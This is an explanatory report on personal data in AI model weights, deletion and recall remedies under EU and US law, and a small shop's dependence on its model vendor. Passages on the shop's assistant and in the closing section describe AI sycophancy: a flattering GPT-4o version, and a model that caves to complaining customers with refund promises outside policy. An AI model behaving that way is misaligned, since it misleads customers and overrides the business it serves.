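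Anonymity can also differ between holders. An independent research institute that received the tuned model for its own purposes, and had no realistic way to connect the toaster with a name, might hold anonymous data while the shop did not. Anonymous data becomes personal again once better techniques make identification likely, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identification. This weakens the Hamburg authority's argument, which relied on how much effort attacks took in 2024.

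An answer about a named person remains personal data even if no test finds personal data in the weights. The EDPB gives the example of "Green is a popular colour", which is an anonymous statement. If someone infers from it that Connor likes green, that inference is personal data about Connor. On this reasoning, the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was his personal data once ChatGPT produced it, even if the weights held no record of it. He could demand that the output be corrected, but the weights might contain nothing to erase.

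The rules may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it, but LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reported in July that the member states' compromise text had dropped the proposal. The consultation on the draft anonymisation guidelines and a second draft about web scraping ran until 30 October 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, 2026).

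### Filters now, deletion later

The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), concerns companies that collect training data from the web, so it applies to the vendor's base model and not to the shop's own chats. The EDPB accepts that, with current techniques, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training.

The EDPB's draft covers especially sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions, that a scraper collects by accident. A developer should exclude risky sources beforehand and delete any such data it later finds in the dataset. It should also make the model resist extraction and filter its outputs. If sensitive data still appears in an answer, the company must act immediately, for example by strengthening the filter or blocking certain prompts. It should consider unlearning "in the longer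 term". The EDPB adds that unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. Experiments on approximate unlearning suggest that it cannot yet do so, so for now the draft mostly asks for suppression.

National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that filters do not reduce the intrusion on a person's rights, because her data stays in the weights. It also criticises the precedent the EDPB relies on, a 2019 ruling that gave search engines some leeway with sensitive data. A search engine, unlike a model's developer, can undo the harm by removing a result for one person, who can check that it has done so.

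The first objection is right about the weights, but search engines differ less from models than the article suggests. Delisting leaves the page in the search engine's index, much as a filter that blocks answers about a name leaves the information in the model. The objection is stronger on checking, because a person can search for her name and see that a link has gone, but a few clean answers from a model are weak evidence that it won't reveal the information in others.

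Before the EDPB's 2024 opinion, the campaign group Privacy International urged a stricter approach. Its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* argues that regulators must not permit technologies whose design cannot uphold people's rights. On that view, the difficulty of deleting data from a model is a reason to keep the model off the market and does not excuse leaving the data in it. The EDPB has not adopted so strict a position.

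The EDPB says that a developer that does not need to know whom its data describes does not have to gather extra information just to answer requests. In that case, the rights to rectification and erasure do not apply until the person supplies details that identify her. Someone who wants her data removed from a collection that is not indexed by person, such as OpenAI's, should therefore send the exact text, the web address and the date along with her name.

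### The annulled fine and what remains of enforcement

The EDPB's 2024 opinion says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, data protection authorities may impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, taking into account the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. Authorities may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

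Enforcement has been much weaker. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had informed people poorly, had not properly reported a data breach and had no age checks. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

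Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the annulled Garante decision had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. When the article appeared, the Garante could still appeal, and the court had not published its reasons, so it was unclear whether the judges had rejected the findings or only the size of the penalty. The annulment did not decide whether weights contain personal data, and neither a fine nor a publicity campaign would have changed the weights.

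Informal pressure has achieved more. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, with output filters and measures to remove identifying details. The Irish authority also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train Grok. These measures mostly affected what companies collected or what users saw, so they do little for someone whose data is already in a finished model.

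OpenAI's European base is now in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority leads on ongoing complaints, including Holmen's. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the move may have absorbed or paused several national investigations.

### Two copyright rulings on what weights hold

Courts in London and Munich considered a similar question under copyright law within a week of each other. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London examined the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights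 did not store Getty's pictures and never had.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November, the Regional Court in Munich reached the opposite result for song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. The court held that the weights contained the lyrics, even if only as probabilities spread across many parameters. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover a model that retains the works.

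The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different statutes to different evidence, and a model may memorise one famous song but hardly any of its other training texts. Neither ruling settles the law, because the Munich judgment was not final when the court delivered it, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

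The Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's view that a text disappears once training turns it into relations between fragments. But a copy under copyright law is not the same as personal data. Copyright protects a song's wording, so a loose summary in the weights would not normally infringe it. Data protection law covers the fact that a named customer got her money back on day 75, however it is worded, so a model could hold her personal data without holding a copy of her chat.

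### American orders to destroy models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy whole models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* quotes the reasoning of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, that a company should not profit from data it collected illegally or from any algorithm built with that data.

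The first order, in 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. It covered algorithms and equations that "originated, in whole or in part," from that data. The order set a precedent but had little effect on the company, which was already insolvent.

The case of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was a more serious test. In a January 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete, within 90 days, all models it had developed even partly with unlawfully obtained user data. A year later, under its new name Paravision, it reported that it had done so. The evidence for the deletion is the company's own compliance report, though Mintz treats it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

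In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and its owner WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, alleging that they had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Similar orders followed against Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast. The Rite Aid order extended the remedy to a complaint that was mainly about how a system was used. The pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC objected that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

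### The Clarifai deletion

A similar case from 2026 did not produce such an order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai's founder had asked for the data. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer, and nobody told the users.

On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group. Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The settlement bars OkCupid and Match for 20 years from misrepresenting their data practices. It requires no payment or deletion (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

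Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, according to a document Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the company did not say how long the models had been in use, and that it is unknown whether anything derived from them survives elsewhere.

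All the evidence of deletion therefore comes from Clarifai. Deleting a whole model is simpler than unlearning, and no membership test is needed if the weights are really gone. But to confirm the deletion, an outsider would still have to look for backups, customers' copies and later models built from the deleted one, and no such inspection is publicly known.

### Signs of a change at the FTC

On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He added that no option had been ruled out and that a remedy has to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford read this as a possible move away from deletion, which had been common in privacy settlements under the previous chair, Lina Khan. They point out that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require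 deletion either.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the federal government told the FTC to review its earlier orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach", with less enforcement against what AI tools can do and continued enforcement against false claims about them.

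The Rytr case is only indirect evidence about model deletion. The order banned a service but did not require Rytr to destroy a model. The FTC set the order aside because it found no violation of the law. A company that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data would be in a different position. Still, two privacy settlements that did not require deletion and a commissioner's remarks suggest that the FTC will order deletion less often.

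That would leave a gap, because the FTC cannot impose fines for a first violation of the kind alleged against OkCupid. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski suggests that commissioners had promoted model deletion partly as a substitute for financial remedies lost in 2021, when the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using one of its main powers to recover companies' unlawful profits. Model deletion orders began before that ruling, but most came after it.

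### Whether to destroy whole models

Destroying every copy of a model and everything derived from it has a large technical advantage, because nobody has to prove that an unlearning method worked. It also spares authorities the difficulty of putting a price on lost privacy, and it stops the model from disclosing the same data again. A company that expects to lose its model has a stronger reason to check its data than one that expects a modest fine.

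In *The Deletion Remedy*, which Kaminski reviews, Daniel Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC has in effect followed a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete a whole model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. Suppose 10 million of a base model's 10 trillion training tokens came from an unlawfully copied forum. The company would have to delete the entire model because of a millionth of its training data. Wilf-Townsend argues that for the largest language models, the principle of making wrongdoers give up their gains does not justify this result.

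He proposes asking how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. A low share would not rule out destruction, since a court would also consider how culpable the company was, what hardship each side would suffer, and whether fine-tuning, unlearning or filters would be enough. Kaminski replies that calculating the share would bring back the valuation problem that destruction avoids. Technical evidence supports her, because methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data can disagree. However, filters only suppress the data, and approximate unlearning often leaves traces. Retraining without the unlawful data is the most convincing alternative where a company can afford it.

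Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, distinguishes destroying a model because it was built from unlawful data from destroying it because its use harms people, as with Rite Aid. She compares the second to a product recall, which does not require proof of wrongdoing and can begin with a warning or a repair. The shop has one problem of each kind. The toaster customer objects to the use of her record, so removing its influence would satisfy her whatever the assistant then says about refunds. The late refund promises are a defect in use, so a repair that reliably stopped them would be enough.

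Lee's main concern is that destroying a base model may hurt businesses that did nothing wrong. Many businesses build on the same model, so they may suffer more than the company that broke the law, which may be elsewhere in the supply chain. The shop's adapter, for example, works only with the base model on which the vendor trained it. If an authority had that model destroyed because of an unlawfully copied forum, the shop would lose its assistant even though its own chats were lawful. It would have to fine-tune another model and repeat its audits. An order against the shop's adapter, by contrast, would harm no other customer. An authority could reduce the damage from destroying a widely used base model by allowing time for a retrained replacement, but people whose data is in the old model would then have to wait for its deletion.

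Outside FTC cases, American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies, and a court could apply this to a model that reproduces protected works.

### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can act against a general-purpose model without showing that its developer used anyone's data unlawfully. Where necessary and appropriate, it may request that a provider:

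- take measures to comply with its general duties under the Act, which include documenting the model and having a copyright policy;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level; or
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its request. Before the request is made, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, as it may under Article 92. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

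The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the terms presumably mean something similar for models. Withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers systems that people already have, and means returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. A vendor could recall a hosted model by switching off access. Neither measure requires the vendor to erase the weights, so the behaviour and any personal data could remain in the model. The vendor could then try to correct the fault and offer the model again.

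Late refund promises would almost certainly never lead to a recall, but the shop's assistant would stop working if the Commission had its base model recalled for an unrelated danger. Article 93 sets no transition period for such customers, although the Commission could consider their interests when it decides what is appropriate.

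## Dependence on the vendor

The shop is much more likely to lose its assistant because of a product decision than an official recall. Vendors regularly retire old models, and customers then lose anything they built on those models that they can't move elsewhere. They also lose evidence, because nobody outside the vendor can audit, correct or retrain a model that no longer runs.

### What a customer can take away

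| Item | Can the shop take it? | Is it useful with another vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 chats | Yes, it has the originals | Yes, for a new index and for any model the shop can fine-tune |
| System prompt | Yes, the part it wrote | Yes, though another model may follow it differently |
| Test questions, saved answers and grading rules | Yes, if it exports them in time | The questions are, but the old results describe only the old model |
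| Fine-tuned weights of a closed model | Usually not | No, without the base model |
| Embeddings | Often | Only with the model that produced them |

A vendor that handed over the shop's adapter would be giving it very little, because an adapter does nothing without the base model.

To change vendors, the shop most needs its chats and the list of the 50 bad ones. If it fine-tunes another vendor's model on the other 9,950, the new model will never have been trained on the 50. For the shop's own data, changing vendors therefore has the same result as exact retraining.

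### OpenAI's timetable

Suppose the vendor is OpenAI and the assistant is a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini. In May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Since July, only customers that have used a tuned model within the previous 60 days have been able to order new training. They will lose that option too on 15 December 2026, a date OpenAI brought forward from 6 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions for developers, along with every model that customers have tuned from them.

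OpenAI is also closing two tools that the shop might have used. Evals stores test questions, runs them and grades the answers. OpenAI has scheduled it to become read-only on 31 October and to close on 30 November, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. Reusable prompts, which customers store with OpenAI, have the same closing date.

| Date | What ends | Effect on audits | Effect on corrections | Effect on retraining |
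|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | Evals | The shop needs its own copy of the tests and another tool to run them | It needs the same tool to test a correction | It needs the same tool to test a retrained model |
| 30 November 2026 | Reusable prompts | The shop needs the old text to repeat a test exactly | A corrected prompt is lost unless the shop has moved it into its own software | None |
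| 15 December 2026 | New fine-tuning jobs | The shop can't order a comparison model without the 50 chats | Corrective fine-tuning is no longer possible | This is the last day to order a model without the 50 chats |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their tuned versions | Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the March findings | The shop has to test its prompt and filter on a new model | No tuned model remains in service |

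If the shop ordered a clean model on 15 December, it could use the model for about 30 days. Retraining makes sense only if the shop needs a safer assistant over Christmas or wants to find out how much the 50 chats contributed.

The shutdown will end the tuned model's refund promises but may not erase its weights, so the shop should delete the tuned model explicitly.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It costs less per token than any of the four older models, but by default it reasons before answering. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that this can raise costs, slow down answers and break older software that relies on tool calls. OpenAI offers no newer model that the shop could tune, so the shop would have to rely on a prompt and its index. The new model never trained on the shop's chats, but the 50 bad ones could still influence its answers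 if they are still in the index.

### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. For preview models, the notice may be as short as two weeks. It announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, and gave no reason for the shorter notice. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it was removing the same models from ChatGPT, it told developers there were no changes for them "at this time".

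Customers have occasionally changed a vendor's decision to withdraw a model. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. Developers now have less reason to expect a similar extension. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired it.

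Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for them) to keep using a model after its shutdown. OpenAI offers this only "in some cases" and through its sales team. On its deprecations page, it does not give a price or say whether the offer includes tuned models. OpenAI is unlikely to prioritise a shop with one customer service assistant.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

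Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own service, Foundry, and retires them on a different timetable. In mid-2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 1 October 2027 and of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, about nine months longer than OpenAI planned to. It also planned to let them train new versions until at least April 2027.

The shop could not transfer its tuned model to Microsoft. In February 2026, Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and tune the model again, provided they started by 31 March (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A business that learned in October of OpenAI's shutdown was more than six months too late to tune GPT-4o at Microsoft.

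For ordinary models, Microsoft promises less notice than OpenAI. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* gives the minimum as 60 days for generally available models and 30 for previews. Microsoft names no replacement for 20 of the 29. It says retirement dates are not "extendable", but it has moved at least one, and customers can't plan around such changes. Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule gave 1 October 2026 for the oldest GPT-4o version on KBY's list, which now retires on 14 January 2027.

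In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to keep running the models, because the cost of doing so grows roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, is an exception. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model and developers can apply for access, but Anthropic makes no such commitment for later models.

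Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights helps with audits, since the company could run an old model again if a regulator or court needed to examine it. But this also preserves any personal data in the weights, so the commitment could conflict with an order to delete a model. The commitment also doesn't mention versions that customers have tuned.

### Why embeddings from two models don't match

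The shop can often download its embeddings, but they work only with the model that produced them, because each embedding model learns its own way of assigning positions to texts. Similarly, "ten centimetres up" leads to different places on two maps of the same town if one has north at the top and the other has east.

In the shop's index, the question about returning a kettle had the embedding (0.80, 0.60). Suppose a new model places every text a quarter turn further round, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The question is now (−0.60, 0.80), while the index still holds the old embeddings:

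| Stored chat | Old embedding | Similarity to the question, old model | Similarity to the question, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff refund a toaster on day 75 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Staff explain that refunds end after 30 days | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | −0.35 |
| Customer asks where a parcel is | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The search now returns the chat about the parcel as a perfect match. The new model is as good as the old one, because turning every embedding by the same angle leaves the distances between them unchanged. The error comes only from comparing one model's embeddings with the other's. Real models also differ in which texts they place close together, and many produce embeddings of different lengths, which software can't compare.

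If a vendor retires an embedding model, the stored embeddings remain, but the customer can't embed new questions to search them. OpenAI shut down its first-generation embedding models in January 2024, after six months' notice. Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule retires all the OpenAI embedding models it sells on 15 April 2027. OpenAI had not announced an end date for them by mid-November, and an April forum post, *Deprecation notice*, carries a correction that text-embedding-3-small is not being deprecated. A Microsoft customer could therefore buy the same model from OpenAI and keep its index, but it should first re-embed a few stored texts to check that the results match.

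### Drift-Adapter

The usual solution is to embed every text again with the new model and rebuild the index. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) presents a way to postpone this by translating the new model's embedding of each question into the old model's coordinate system. In the example, the translation would be a quarter turn back, from (x, y) to (y, −x), which restores (0.80, 0.60).

With real models, the translation has to be learned. The operator embeds a sample of stored texts with the new model, pairs each result with the old embedding, and looks for the function g that minimises

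average of ‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

Vejendla tested three forms of the translation g: a rotation, a simplified linear formula that can also stretch and shift, and a small neural network. Each index held a million items, and each translation was trained on 20,000 pairs. The score is the share of the correct top ten results that the search still found, relative to a complete re-embedding.

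| Data | No translation | Rotation | Linear formula | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Short texts labelled by emotion | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| Images | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.978 |

Training the network took about a minute on one graphics card (GPU), and translating a question took less than 10 microseconds. With only 5,000 pairs, the score on news articles was above 0.97. Most of the remaining errors involved rare names and texts on the border between two topics, so results for a question about an unusual product might be worse than average.

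The method works less well when the models are very different. When the starting point was a much older and simpler embedding model, the best score was 0.715. In a test where half the data had shifted differently from the other half, a single translation scored 0.85, while two separate translations averaged 0.94.

Without any translation, a search that mixed two separately trained models found 59–72% of the right results among a million items. This is surprisingly high, because nothing in separate training makes two models assign similar positions, so the search should have found almost none. The models may have been unusually compatible, and the results need confirmation with other pairs.

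Vejendla warns that the method can't be trained as described if the old model is no longer available. But an operator that still has the texts and their old embeddings can create the training pairs by embedding the same texts with the new model. New texts are harder to add because the old model can't embed them. The operator would have to store translated embeddings, which are only approximate, so it would still eventually need to rebuild the index.

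### What a move would cost

Re-embedding a small index takes so little compute that postponing it is pointless. Vejendla estimates that a million items take 0.5–1 hour on one GPU, so the shop's 10,000 chats would take at most 36 seconds. Elsewhere in the paper, Vejendla gives about 100 GPU-hours for the same million items, and the claim that Drift-Adapter cuts compute more than a hundredfold depends on this higher figure. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, re-embedding a million items would cost at most $3 by the first estimate and about $300 by the second.

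The rest of the move costs more. Suppose the shop switches to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash without fine-tuning it. On 1 January 2027, its price will double to $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Each question uses 2,000 input tokens, including the prompt and retrieved chats, and 200 output tokens. The shop answers 20,000 questions a month and pays its staff $30 an hour.

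| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding 10,000 chats again | 36 seconds of GPU time | $0.03 |
| Asking the 300 refund questions with and without retrieval | 1.2 million tokens of input, 120,000 of output | $2.70 |
| Reading the 600 answers | 30 seconds each, or 5 hours in total | $150 |
| A month of normal use | 40 million tokens of input, 4 million of output | $90 |

The main cost of changing models is the staff time spent checking the new one. The shop has to repeat this check every time it is forced to change models, because neither the old refund rate nor the old fixes carry over. The price increase adds $45 a month.

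Before the shop rebuilds its index, it should also remove the 50 bad chats from the source files, or the rebuild will bring them back.

### Open-weight models and self-hosting

With an open-weight model, the shop can download the base model and keep it. The shop probably wouldn't get worse answers than it now gets from GPT-4.1 mini, which dates from April 2025, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Hosting companies retire open models too, and KBY's list includes Kimi K2.5 and five versions of Microsoft's Phi-4. But a customer with copies of the weights and its adapter can run the same model elsewhere.

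If the shop ran the model itself, the vendor couldn't silently change it or retire it. The shop could keep the versions from before and after fine-tuning, examine activations, run the model in a fully repeatable mode, and fine-tune it again without the 50 chats at any time. It would also know where the backups are.

Unlearning would still be difficult. If the toaster customer's story was in the base model's training data, the shop would have no reliable way to remove it. Even if the shop could afford to retrain the base model, it might not have the training data, because the developers of many open-weight models don't release it. The customer would also be no better able to check a deletion than before, since she would have to trust the shop instead of the vendor.

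Self-hosting also costs more at this scale. One GPU rented at $3 an hour costs about $2,190 a month, compared with $90 for the hosted model. The shop would need to answer nearly 490,000 questions a month to break even, before paying anyone to maintain and secure the system. A cheaper compromise is an open-weight model at a hosting company that charges by the token and lets customers download their adapters.

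### Escrow

Software buyers sometimes protect themselves through escrow. The supplier deposits a copy of its program with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or drops the product. The same arrangement could cover model weights, but the deposit would have to include the base model, the adapter and the software that runs them. A vendor is unlikely to deposit its most valuable asset for one shop, because every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

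A more realistic escrow agreement would let the third party run the old model for audits without releasing the weights to anyone. This would preserve the evidence, and a large customer or a regulator might be able to negotiate such an agreement. It would also need to cover deletion, because a deletion order that applied only to the vendor's own machines would leave the escrow copy intact.

### Contract terms and the EU Data Act

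A shop with enough bargaining power could ask for the following terms:

- advance notice of changes to the model, the hidden prompt or the filters;
- continued access to the old version for long enough to repeat an audit;
- permission to run large numbers of test queries;
- export of chats, prompts, logs, test results and embeddings in a standard format; and
- deletion of the tuned weights and all backups by a fixed date, with written confirmation.

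Most small customers have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but in the EU the Data Act gives them some rights. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 2025 and probably cover hosted models and indexes. Lindahl's *New requirements for cloud portability in the EU Data Act* explains that a provider must remove obstacles to moving to a competitor or to the customer's own machines. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the contract cannot require more than two months' notice to start a switch, and it must allow at least 30 days to retrieve data and guarantee full erasure afterwards.

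Whether these rights reach fine-tuned weights depends partly on the definition of "digital assets". The law firm Bird & Bird quotes a definition that covers items the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider. The shop's right to use its tuned model normally comes from that contract, in which case the weights don't qualify. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reads the term to mean essentially content that the customer uploaded.

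The second is "exportable data", which covers input and output data that the customer's use of the service directly or indirectly generates or helps to generate. Embeddings of the shop's chats fit this description fairly well. The shop could argue that its adapter does too, since it supplied every training example and paid for the training. The vendor would reply that, as Faegre Drinker notes, the definition excludes anything protected by the vendor's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. Lindahl gives software code and business-critical algorithms as examples of what a provider may withhold. The vendor has the stronger argument if the base model is closed. If the base model is open, the vendor has much less to keep secret, and the shop has a better claim to the adapter.

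The exclusion may also weaken the shop's right to deletion. The Data Act guarantees erasure of exportable data and digital assets, so if tuned weights are neither, it doesn't require the vendor to erase them when the shop leaves. Data protection law might require erasure if the weights contain personal data, but a contract clause would be more certain. The Act also doesn't prevent a vendor from retiring a model. It helps customers take their data elsewhere, but the shop would still have to build and test a new assistant.

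### The case for central hosting

Central hosting also has an important safety advantage, because a vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once. OpenAI, for example, rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. If people had been able to download that version, many copies would have stayed in use, and OpenAI could only have asked their owners to replace them. The same applies to a model that reveals personal data or that a court has ordered its developer to destroy.

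Retiring old models can also help, since it takes those with known faults out of use. But customers have no say in the timing, and an update that fixes a problem for one customer may create one for another. A vendor can reduce this conflict by keeping dated snapshots available for a long time and withdrawing one early only for a serious fault.

If a vendor found that its base model gave in too easily to complaining customers, it could add a filter for every shop the same day and release a better model later. A shop that ran its own copy would have to hear about the fault, install the new weights, tune them on its 9,950 chats and repeat its refund questions before customers saw any improvement.
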